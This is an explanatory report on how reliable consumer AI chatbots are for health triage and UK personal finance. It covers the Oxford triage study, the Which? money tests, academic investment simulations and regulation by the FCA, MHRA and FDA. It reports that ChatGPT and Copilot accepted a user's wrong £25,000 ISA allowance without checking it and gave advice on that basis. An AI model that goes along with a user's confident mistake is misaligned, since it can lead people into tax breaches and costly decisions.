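*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, also in *Nature Medicine*, tested this directly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), led from the University of Oxford, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to work through at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any source they would normally choose, which for most meant a search engine or a health website. Command R+ was included because it could search the web, whereas GPT-4o and Llama 3 answered from training alone.

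When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models' answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were worse at naming conditions than the people who used their own sources, and no better at choosing the level of care.

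The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, well below 94.9%, often because people had left out important symptoms. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. A chatbot typically offered more than one possible condition, and people had no reliable way to tell which was right. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain to a chatbot in similar terms, and it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

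The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario, so they may have tried less hard than someone with real chest pain. They also couldn't report anything the scenario did not contain, such as how the pain changed when they moved. But the control group had the same limits, so they don't explain why the chatbots gave no advantage.

OpenAI replied to the triage study that a conversation lets the assistant ask for more information, but it also lets the patient leave out the symptom that matters. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) argues for teaching the public how to use these tools. Some teaching would help, but people rarely know which of their symptoms are important, and an assistant that asks about them would reach far more users than a course.

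### Results on newer models

The Oxford team tested models from 2024, and OpenAI has replaced the models that ChatGPT Health used in January. When OpenAI launched the wider version in July, it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, had become better at recognising when someone needs urgent care and at asking for missing context. It also reported that every GPT-5.6 model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's own test of difficult health tasks. Physicians tested the product with connected health data before release.

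These are real improvements on the weaknesses that both studies found, but a higher HealthBench score does not show that patients make better decisions. One model's 95% score on the Oxford scenarios would have suggested that it was ready for the public, but testing it with members of the public showed otherwise. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model. The simulated patients did better than the real participants and did not reliably predict how real people would do. A convincing test of a newer model would need to repeat the Oxford design with it.

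Jia and colleagues, including Omar and Klang from the Mount Sinai team, tested OpenEvidence, the medical search assistant for physicians, on triage. According to the paper's title, it tended to err by recommending too much care. That is usually safer than recommending too little, though it can crowd emergency departments and cost uninsured patients a lot of money.

### Where the FDA and the MHRA stand

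On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content. The paper proposed judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. ChatGPT Health would probably rank low on independence, since it only advises, but high on possible harm, since wrong advice could lead someone with ketoacidosis to stay at home.

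The FDA also suggested a "competency assessment" before sale, loosely modelled on the training of physicians. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026), the assessment would combine benchmark tests with clinical confirmation. The Oxford results strongly support including ordinary users in the clinical part. After approval, manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product. That would matter for ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI changed its models within months of the launch.

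The paper concerns products that are already devices, so it leaves open whether a consumer chatbot is one. It is not new policy, as the trade publication MedTech Dive notes. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, even though consumer tools were spreading. Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comment most relevant to OpenAI came from a business lobby, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the group supports judging risk on those two scales but asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition. The agency plans to use the responses in future guidance. For now, companies have the January guidance, and the FDA has wide discretion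 over when to enforce it.

A UK National Commission proposed new rules on 10 September (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026), and the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026). Accepting them did not change the law, so the 2002 regulations still determine which chatbots the MHRA can regulate as devices. Under the approach the MHRA set out in 2023, ordinary ChatGPT would probably fall outside those regulations. If OpenAI brought ChatGPT Health to Britain with the same features and marketing, it would find it much harder to argue that the product also falls outside them.

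## The Which? tests of investment, tax and debt questions

Which? has tested AI assistants on money questions twice, in September 2025 and in 2026. The assistants were fairly good at explaining how financial products work. They did much worse when the answer depended on current rates or the user's country, or when the question contained a mistake.

### Six tools and 40 questions

In a test published in November 2025, Which? put 40 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews, Copilot, Perplexity and Meta AI. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Researchers asked them from a UK location with a clean browser each time. Specialists, including staff from Which?'s money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility mostly meant giving clear warnings, such as advice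 to consult a professional before acting. AI Overviews always search the web, but it is unknown whether the other tools did so for any given question.

Perplexity scored 71%, AI Overviews 70%, Gemini 69%, Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. The top four scores are so close that slightly different marking could have reversed their order. When the American personal finance site Money graded ChatGPT and Gemini, its graders sometimes disagreed by two full letter grades.

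Each score combines marks for five qualities, so it is not the percentage of answers that were right. If the criteria count equally, as they did in the 2026 test, an answer that gets 5 marks out of 20 for accuracy and 16 for each of the other four scores 69 out of 100, slightly above Copilot's average. Such an answer could give the wrong tax rate but be clear and relevant and include sensible warnings.

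The overall scores also combine subjects. AI Overviews narrowly beat Gemini overall, but Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, the fuller Which? account of the test, reports that Gemini did better on money. Google showed an overview for only 28 of the 40 questions, and Which? scaled the score up to compensate, which assumes the 12 missing overviews would have been just as good. If Google withholds overviews from harder questions, and those 12 would have scored 50%, its overall score would be 64%, the same as ChatGPT's.

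### The £25,000 ISA question

An ISA is a British account in which savings or investments grow tax-free. Adults can pay in up to £20,000 each tax year across all their ISAs. Which? asked a question that overstated this limit: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?"

Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice on investing £25,000, although both scored higher overall than Meta AI, which came last.

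The error probably didn't come from a web page, because almost any current guide to ISAs gives the correct limit. ChatGPT and Copilot more likely took the figure from the question and never checked it. If they searched, they may have looked up investments rather than the allowance.

Which? warned that the advice could lead someone to break the rules of HMRC, the UK tax authority. A provider will normally refuse more than £20,000 in one tax year, so the easiest way to exceed the limit is to split the money between two providers. HMRC usually contacts the saver after the tax year ends and can have the excess removed from the ISA. The saver then owes any tax due on what the excess earned. At 4% interest, £5,000 earns £200 a year, and a higher-rate taxpayer who had used up their tax-free interest allowance would owe £80.

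That saver would have owed the same £80 if they had put the £5,000 in an ordinary savings account from the start. The mistake instead leaves them with paperwork and a missed chance to use the money better, such as by paying it into a pension or waiting for the next year's allowance. The example is more worrying for what it suggests about how assistants respond to a user's confident mistake, because the same response could cost far more with a pension withdrawal.

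From April 2027, savers under 65 will be able to put only £12,000 of their £20,000 annual ISA allowance into cash. Many older web pages will still give the cash limit as £20,000, so an assistant could get it wrong even when the question contains no error.

### Tax refunds and weak sources

Which? also asked the tools how to find the right tax code and claim back overpaid tax. ChatGPT and Perplexity discussed HMRC's free online refund tool but linked to refund companies alongside it. Laughlin describes these companies as notorious for high fees and spurious charges, and has heard of some submitting fraudulent or deliberately incomplete claims.

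The possible loss here is larger than in the ISA example, and it could happen even if neither assistant said anything false. A company that keeps 40% of a £500 refund takes £200 for a claim the customer could have made for free. If the company invents expenses, HMRC will generally pursue the taxpayer for the money, because the claim is in the taxpayer's name.

Laughlin wrote that AI search companies had not yet settled on how to make money from such answers, so the assistants probably found these links through ordinary searching rather than paid placement. He compared the links with the advertisements that search engines have shown for years, including some for American travel visas at more than five times the official fee.

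The assistants often gave vague or dubious sources, and sometimes none. But 34% of people in Which?'s survey believed that AI draws on authoritative sources. Of those who used AI to search the web, 47% trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, as did 65% of frequent users. About one person in six relied on AI for financial advice. Laughlin was surprised by how rarely answers to legal or financial questions included advice to consult a registered professional.

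### The 2026 follow-up

In 2026, Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 common personal finance questions, chosen from search trends. The questions covered pensions, debt, investing, saving, insurance, tax, mortgages and equity release (borrowing against or selling part of a home while living in it). The markers gave up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility.

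| Tool | 2025 overall, four subjects | 2026 overall, money only | 2026 accuracy | 2026 ethical responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% | 60% |
| AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Every tool tested twice scored lower the second time. This does not show that the tools got worse or better, because the questions and criteria had changed and money may be a harder subject than the mixture used in 2025. Perplexity fell from first place to joint last, partly because it gave too few warnings.

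Which? published no scores by topic, but it named the three questions on which the tools scored highest: tips on paying off debt, how equity release works and how much the state pension is worth. All three have general answers that many websites explain. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools sensibly asked for the user's salary, and three also asked about the deposit.

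The assistants struggled with facts that change. When asked how to trace a lost pension, ChatGPT recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT invented a product, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the others failed to find the best ones. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that the government had replaced in October 2024. The main rate for higher-rate taxpayers rose from 20% to 24%, so someone with a taxable gain of £10,000 who relied on the old rate would set aside £2,000 but owe £2,400.

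When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini also gave answers for the wrong country. They said that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, which is an American practice. British insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years. A customer who followed the American rule could leave out a heart problem from last year and have a claim refused.

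The investment answers were also centred on the US. Several omitted basic points, such as the risk of losing money and the usual advice to hold shares for at least five years. AI Overviews cited an Instagram reel about ISAs and an American enthusiast's YouTube video promoting shares. In the Which? podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?* (Rowe), Josh Wilson, the journalist who ran the test, describes the sources as a "hodgepodge" of government sites and social media posts.

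### The companies' replies

Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, which is a fair criticism of the scores. If marks typically varied by 20 points between questions, the margin of error on each tool's average would be about 10 points either way. That is wider than the gap between first and last place, although comparisons between tools are somewhat more reliable because all five answered the same questions. But the small sample does not excuse the individual errors. Wilson argues that even if only one user in 20 got such answers, the scope for harm would be enormous.

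OpenAI replied that its own tests, with ChatGPT's search tool switched on, gave different results. It had also recommended that tool after the 2025 test. Some of ChatGPT's answers in 2026 included links, one of them to a Reddit thread about council tax, so it evidently searched the web for some questions. It may have invented the savings account by answering from its training alone, without searching. If so, the error supports OpenAI's advice but also shows the risk of letting the software decide when to search, or relying on users to turn on a setting they have never heard of.

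Microsoft pointed to Copilot's linked citations and said it did not design its AI services to replace professional advice. Google said that Gemini recommends professionals on sensitive subjects. Meta did not comment on the 2025 test, and Perplexity did not respond to either test.

A member of the House of Lords asked the government about the 2025 findings. In *Financial Services*, a written answer for the Treasury, Livermore (2025) acknowledged that people increasingly use general-purpose models for financial decisions. He cited a new regime under which banks and pension providers can suggest products to their customers, but announced no measures aimed at inaccurate chatbots.

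### Academic tests of investment advice

Academic researchers have tested investment advice on a much larger scale and viewed its general direction more favourably. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to an assistant about their finances, and kept 952 sets. They adapted the messages to simulated people of different ages and incomes, sent them to GPT-5.2, and calculated what would happen to someone who followed the advice every year. It is unknown whether the model searched the web.

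The simulated people managed their money much as economists recommend. Nearly all invested in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds, and reduced the share of their money in stocks after age 45. Virtually all had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, whereas many of the real respondents had saved little at any age. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

GPT-5.2 was weaker on the finer details, where it relied on round numbers and rules of thumb. It advised people who lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to cut back more gradually, which is one of the main reasons to have savings. It also seldom advised people to rebalance their portfolios after prices changed. For example, if someone puts $6,000 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds and the stocks rise by half, stocks go from 60% of the portfolio to 69%, and the investor is taking more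 risk than they chose.

The model also recommended a higher share of stocks to men than to women. About two-thirds of the gap arose because men and women wrote different messages. The rest came from gender itself, which the researchers tested by adding a label such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical messages. In simulations, men's messages led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than women's.

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether models use everything a client tells them. They created 1,000 fictional clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied independently, and asked four OpenAI models to build each one a portfolio from 20 products. They then trained simpler statistical models to predict the recommendations and measure how much each detail mattered. For most of the models, the client's stated appetite for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight.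 GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, weighted the details more evenly.

No single portfolio is correct for a given client. Appetite for risk should matter a lot in choosing one, but job security and how soon the client needs the money matter too. Suppose a 30-year-old with a secure job and a 68-year-old who needs the money in two years both call themselves aggressive investors. If each has £50,000 with 80% in stocks, and stocks fall by 40%, each loses £16,000, but the younger one can wait longer for a recovery.

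Ross and Lo also ran every case with and without web search, so their study helps in judging OpenAI's advice to switch it on. With search on, all four models spread the money across more types of investment, but three of them also gave different clients more similar portfolios. For GPT-5.4, average similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical. Ross and Lo suggest that searching steers the models towards the same currently prominent products.

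Meanwhile, GPT-5.4's explanations improved with search. Two other AI models rated its reasoning deeper with search than without in 83% of comparisons. A client could therefore get a less personal recommendation that is explained more convincingly.

Assistants may also assess the same investor differently. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) tested models on 1,720 investor profiles and found that the models differed notably in how correctly and consistently they assessed appetite for risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and Llama all adjusted to a user's age, wealth and experience, but to different degrees.

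These results are consistent with Which?'s. A low-cost diversified fund is a reasonable default for many people, so a model can give sound general advice while taking little account of the individual. The academic tests did not check whether the model gave this year's tax rates correctly or whether a savings account existed, and Which? found some of the clearest errors on those points.

### What a safe answer about debt must establish

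Tips for paying off debt were among the best answers in Which?'s 2026 test, and other research also suggests that general debt advice is easier for models than tax. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes a small model built for personal finance, which made most of its factual errors on tax and insurance and the fewest on budgeting and debt management. However, in *Can AI Help with Your Personal Finances?* (2024), ten older general-purpose versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got only 43% to 73% of questions on loans and debt right.

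General tips suit people who can afford to repay what they owe, but someone who can't first needs to know which debts are most dangerous to leave unpaid. British advisers call these priority debts. They include rent, mortgage payments, council tax, energy bills and court fines, because people who miss them can lose their home or heating, or face bailiffs. Credit cards and most personal loans are not priority debts, although they often charge the highest interest.

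Suppose a man has £120 a month to spare. He owes £6,000 on credit cards at 25% interest and is behind with his rent and council tax. A common tip is to pay off the debt with the highest interest rate first. Each £120 he pays towards the cards saves about £30 a year in interest, but his landlord may be preparing to evict him. The tip is sound for someone with three credit cards and no arrears, but an assistant can't tell whether a user has arrears without asking.

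The right answer also depends on which part of the UK he lives in. In England and Wales, a debt relief order can write off most debts after a year. It is free, and is meant for people with few assets, debts of no more than £50,000 and no more than £75 a month to spare. Scotland has no debt relief orders, but has its own forms of bankruptcy and a separate repayment scheme. Laughlin found that assistants often overlooked differences between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions.

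The choice of insolvency procedure can matter more than any budgeting tip. An individual voluntary arrangement, or IVA, is a formal agreement to repay part of what a person owes, usually over five or six years. Suppose a woman in England rents her home, has few possessions, owes £12,000 on credit cards and has £70 a month to spare. In an IVA she could pay £4,200 over five years, some of it in fees. With a debt relief order she would probably pay nothing. An IVA suits some people, such as homeowners who want to avoid bankruptcy, but she would not learn about debt relief orders from a page that explains only IVAs.

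Three in ten new clients of the debt charity StepChange do not have enough income to cover their costs (StepChange, 2025), so they have nothing left for repayments and telling them to budget better would not help them. A safe answer would refer them to free advice, which the charities StepChange, National Debtline and Citizens Advice provide. The government-backed site MoneyHelper also has tools for finding an adviser and deciding which bills to pay first.

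### Why commercial pages compete for debt searches

Firms that arrange IVAs take their fees from the customer's payments, and a debt relief order offers them no comparable income. When someone searches for help with debt, these firms therefore have good reason to spend money on reaching that person before a charity does. In a warning that StepChange published, Matthew Upton of Citizens Advice described people "being bombarded with adverts promising quick-fix solutions" and said the adverts lure them into IVAs that they often can't afford.

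Businesses now compete for a place in AI answers as well. The American public relations firm 5WPR publishes a Debt AI Visibility Index, which ranks debt and lending brands by how often assistants mention them. The firm says this "citation share" matters because the people asking are close to choosing a provider. The index is marketing and does not measure the quality of advice, but it shows that firms see these answers as a source of customers.

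Money Wellness, a British debt advice provider, examined debt advice on social media and found that 64% of it was too generic. Some posts promised results "no matter your situation", and some recommended bankruptcy or an individual voluntary arrangement (IVA) without considering the person's circumstances. Assistants that cite Reddit, YouTube and Instagram on other money questions could easily repeat such advice.

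### What debt advisers report

Mills heard from the debt advice sector about clients who had followed incorrect information from a general-purpose assistant before seeking advice. Advisers then had to steer them back to a safer course. He links this to the continued influence effect, in which false information keeps shaping people's decisions even after a correction.

Citizens Advice gave a similar account in *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, its evidence to his review. Its advisers describe clients who refuse to believe them when their advice conflicts with a chatbot's. Some clients had acted on bad AI advice and ended up worse off. The charity also reports answers that cited fictional legal cases.

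Neither account gives the number of clients, names the assistants or establishes whether they had searched the web. Advisers also see a skewed group, since people who sorted out their debts after getting a good answer have no reason to call. The reports are still valuable because they concern real people who acted on the advice, whereas the Which? tests and the academic studies graded or simulated it. Choukhmane and colleagues left managing credit out of their simulation.

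In Australia, the consumer group CHOICE showed Ally Stuart, a counsellor on the National Debt Helpline, a chatbot's answers. She criticised their focus on the US and found their attempts at empathy "jarring and off-putting". Tone matters in debt advice because a client who feels ashamed may stop before mentioning debts such as rent arrears.

It is also unclear how many people in serious debt rely on assistants. The FCA's survey found only that people use AI more for complex matters, such as debt management, than for routine products. Research by the University of Bristol and StepChange found that almost half of people aged 18 to 34 would not use AI for any financial task (McRae, 2026, *Gen Z still wants a human to help with debt advice*). Of the StepChange clients in that age group who took part, 44% said they had borrowed to pay their rent or mortgage. A wrong answer about which debt to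 pay first could put their homes at risk.

Charities don't have enough advisers to meet demand, so some in the sector want to use AI themselves. The Money Advice Liaison Group, which brings together debt advisers and creditors, studied the idea with the AI firm Wyser. They concluded that the sector shouldn't adopt self-service AI without strong safeguards, according to Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026). Wyser's chief executive sees the clearest benefits in reducing advisers' paperwork and offering carefully designed tools to selected clients. The two organisations have since secured funding to teach advisers and people in debt how to judge AI answers, according to the Money Advice Liaison Group's *MALG AI Fluency in Debt Advice Project*.

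Limiting an assistant to official pages would keep out the IVA firms and the refund companies. The British government launched a chatbot of this kind, GOV.UK Chat, in May 2026 to help people find and understand information on its website. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested it and found it helpful for directing people to the right page, but warned that its accuracy may still be limited.

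## The UK financial regulator and the boundary of regulated advice

A saver who loses money by following a wrong answer from ChatGPT usually bears the loss. If an authorised financial adviser had given the same answer, the saver could complain to an ombudsman free of charge. The protection differs because the FCA places general-purpose assistants outside the regulatory perimeter.

### What makes advice regulated

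Legislation, chiefly the Regulated Activities Order 2001, sets the boundary of regulated activity. The FCA publishes guidance on this boundary, but each business must work out for itself whether it needs authorisation, according to the DRCF, a forum of British regulators that deal with digital services. A business that wrongly decides it doesn't need authorisation can commit a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

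The Order covers advice to investors on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. "Index funds usually cost less than managed funds" is too general to count. "This fund charges 0.2% a year" is about a particular investment but is only a fact. "Put your £20,000 in this fund" is an opinion on the merits of buying a particular investment, so it is advice. A chatbot can move from the first statement to the last within a few messages. Professional Adviser's *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary* contrasts an AI that explains an ISA with one that analyses a person's finances, objectives and attitude to risk.

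Mills describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. This has been the test for most authorised firms since 2018. The test for companies without authorisation is wider and can include advice that takes no account of the individual. An AI company without authorisation therefore could not avoid giving regulated advice just by having its assistant ignore what users say about themselves.

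Mortgage advice and debt counselling are separate regulated activities, so an answer about which credit card to pay off first could raise the same legal problem even if it does not mention an investment.

### What an authorised adviser owes

Before recommending an investment, an adviser must ask about the client's finances, aims, experience and ability to bear losses. The recommendation must be suitable for that client. A private client can sue the firm if they lose money because it broke the suitability rules.

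The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, covers much more than advice. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, offer fair value and communicate in a way that lets people make informed decisions. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but the ombudsman can take it into account.

A client with a complaint goes first to the firm, which generally has eight weeks to reply. The Financial Ombudsman Service can then decide what is fair and reasonable and order the firm to pay compensation, up to a limit of more than £400,000. If the firm has collapsed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme generally pays up to £85,000 for bad investment advice. Neither body compensates a client whose suitable fund loses value because markets fell.

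### The same pension question asked three ways

Suppose a 58-year-old woman in England earns £35,000 a year, has £60,000 in a personal pension and owes £45,000 on her mortgage. She asks, "Should I cash in my pension to pay off my mortgage?"

She can take a quarter of the pension, £15,000, tax-free. The other £45,000 would count as income on top of her salary. She would pay 20% on the first £15,270 and 40% on the rest, a total of £14,946 in tax. That leaves £45,054, just enough to clear the mortgage. If she instead took £20,000 in each of three tax years, she would stay below the higher-rate threshold and pay £9,000, assuming her salary and the tax rates didn't change. Taking it all at once would cost her almost £6,000 more in tax, though paying off the mortgage sooner would save some interest. Either way, once she had taken taxable money from the pension, she and her employer could together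 pay in only £10,000 a year with tax relief to pensions of this kind.

An authorised adviser would have to ask about her salary, her other pensions and when she plans to retire before recommending anything. If the adviser told her to take the whole £60,000 without considering the tax, she could complain and might well recover the tax she could have avoided.

Her bank's chatbot would probably explain the tax rules and refer her to Pension Wise, a free government-backed guidance service. Since April 2026, banks and pension companies with the right permission have been able to offer targeted support, which means suggesting a course of action to a group of customers with certain things in common. For example, a chatbot could suggest that people who are still working withdraw their pensions gradually. The bank is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, even if another company built the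 model.

ChatGPT might ask about her salary and give a better answer than the bank's chatbot. But it has no regulatory duty to ask, and if it left out the tax, she would have no ombudsman to complain to. The same applies whether it searched the web or answered from its training alone.

| | Authorised adviser | Bank's chatbot | ChatGPT, on the FCA's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to check that a recommendation suits her | Yes | Yes for a personal recommendation; for targeted support, only that it suits her group | No |
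| Consumer Duty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ombudsman | Yes | Normally | No |
| Compensation scheme if the company fails | Yes | Only for regulated activities | No |

She would still have some protection if she acted on ChatGPT's answer. Before paying out, her pension company must give her risk warnings and offer to book a Pension Wise appointment. She can decline the appointment, and people who already have a confident answer may be more likely to do so.

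### Why the FCA leaves ChatGPT outside

The FCA says it does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but that tools set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. In its annual report on its regulatory perimeter, published on 26 March 2026, the FCA had already flagged the rapid growth of general-purpose tools that offer financial advice (*AI Chatbots Giving Millions of Brits Financial Advice Nobody Approved*).

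The distinction is easy to apply to a service that only recommends funds, but harder to apply when a developer instructs a general-purpose model to act as a British pension planner and sells access to it. The developer would probably need authorisation, even though the same model could give the same answer in ChatGPT without authorisation. Some financial firms have put apps inside ChatGPT, and Mills warns that customers may not know whether the firm or the AI company is responsible when something goes wrong.

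In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor at FS Legal Solicitors, disputes the FCA's position. He and his colleagues tested the claim that users of widely available models do not receive regulated advice by asking several such models for specific financial advice. It is unknown whether the models searched the web.

The wording of the Order gives his side a good starting point because it regulates an activity, whatever technology a company uses. If ChatGPT tells someone to sell a named fund, its answer looks like advice on the merits of selling a particular investment. The Order has no equivalent to the test in medical device law, which is based on what the maker intends a product for, so the FCA needs another legal basis for treating a general-purpose tool differently from a purpose-built one.

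The most likely basis is the requirement that a company carry on the activity "by way of business". Mills explains this as acting continuously and for commercial purposes, which OpenAI plainly does. But a separate Treasury order makes the test stricter for investment advice. Under FCA guidance on that order, the regulated activity must be a business in its own right. OpenAI can argue that its business is a general assistant and that users only occasionally get investment advice from it. Mills also saw no sign of technology companies trying to make financial services a core business.

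Oddly, that argument implies that a company whose assistant answers money questions from 200 million people a month might not be running an advice business, because those people also ask it about recipes and homework, while an adviser with 200 clients clearly is. The FCA's guidance on the business test mentions both the scale of an activity and its share of everything the company does. For ChatGPT, the scale suggests an advice business, but the share suggests otherwise. OpenAI's argument would also be weaker if it offered British users the dedicated personal finance feature it launched in 2026.

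The Order also excludes advice in newspapers and regularly updated information services whose main purpose is not to give investment advice or lead people to trade. ChatGPT's main purpose is neither, but the exclusion was written for publications and applies awkwardly to a private reply to one person's question. Another exclusion can cover overseas companies whose British customers approach them first.

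A ruling that ChatGPT gives regulated advice could affect many other companies. In *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021), an unauthorised firm had persuaded a man to move his pension to an authorised provider and invest it in storage units. The Court of Appeal allowed him to undo his contract with the provider, even though the provider had not given the advice. If the same rule applied to ChatGPT, people who had acted on its answers might try to undo contracts with pension companies that did not know AI was involved. A court can uphold such a contract if that is fair, and probably would if the provider could not have known. The possibility of such claims still gives the FCA a reason to be cautious.

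### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance. His review, published on 6 July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions, eight focus groups and the FCA's survey of 5,026 people.

In the survey, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed. 40% knew that they would have no formal redress if such advice went wrong. The rest believed protections existed or were unsure.

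Yet 67% were worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong. Some people evidently worry about protection without knowing what protection they have. Many focus group participants assumed that safeguards were already in place. One participant asked whether they would be protected if AI lost them a lot of money, or would discover that they had signed a "secret waiver".

According to Mills, 7% of those surveyed lack confidence in using AI but tend to trust its answers, and he considers them vulnerable to over-reliance. Another 19% are confident and uncritical, and tend to underestimate the risks. These percentages describe attitudes, so they don't show how many people have acted on bad advice.

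Figures for particular products are based on far fewer respondents. About 5% of respondents had looked for pension advice in the past year, and 29% of those had used AI, according to Corporate Adviser. That is about 73 people, and the 29% figure has a margin of error of around six percentage points either way.

Mills's first recommendation is that the FCA review how people use general-purpose assistants for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. The review would examine how the advice and business tests apply to conversations with chatbots. The FCA could then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or leave both unchanged. Mills asks for the review within three to six months, so the FCA would need to finish it by 6 January 2027.

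He also recommends that the FCA consider seeking new powers. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can name an activity and let the FCA make rules for it without requiring full authorisation. The FCA might then require assistants to ask about salary and tax before discussing a pension withdrawal. The regime would not necessarily give users access to an ombudsman, so lawmakers might have to provide that separately.

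Another option is to give the FCA direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which the Competition and Markets Authority uses against misleading business practices. Mills also suggests extending the rules for "critical third parties", the suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Those rules currently cover only risks of that kind, so they don't help individual consumers, such as a woman with an unexpected tax bill.

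The strongest argument against regulating AI assistants' financial advice is that few people have another adviser. Only about 9% of British adults receive regulated financial advice in a year, and Mills cites an estimate that people hold £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If authorisation were costly enough, AI companies might block personal money questions in Britain, and people who would have received sound general advice, as many did in the academic simulations, would get none.

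But the current boundary also restricts regulated firms, which do owe duties to their customers. They told Mills that they can't offer support as personal as an unregulated assistant can. The FCA could narrow the difference by imposing some duties on AI companies or by letting regulated firms personalise more, which Mills is open to as AI becomes more reliable. He also proposes a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money, which could give them an alternative to regulated firms and unregulated assistants.

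### What the FCA has done since July

In its first response to the review, the FCA defended its reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm (mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers*). Both apply to authorised firms, so neither directly helps someone who follows ChatGPT's advice.

In August, the FCA published a survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it. According to Katten, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected the ombudsman or compensation scheme to cover them if AI advice went wrong. The survey also found that 38% thought it acceptable to invest based on AI output alone, although 73% knew that AI can be inaccurate and 86% understood that they should check its sources.

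On 19 October, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called on AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial advice through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that she also criticised some regulated firms for building tools that met no defined need, excluded vulnerable customers or had overstated abilities. The FCA can discipline those firms, but under its own interpretation of the regulatory perimeter, it can only ask OpenAI for a disclaimer.

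The same day, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and its testing programmes (FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)). They include a warning against relying too heavily on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). Lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it detected at more than 200 financial companies (Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*). The FCA is also incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

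Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate a change in the law on AI, despite the risks (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)). The FCA can still carry out the perimeter review and rewrite its guidance, since neither needs legislation. But given her answer, the new powers that Mills suggested seem unlikely for now.

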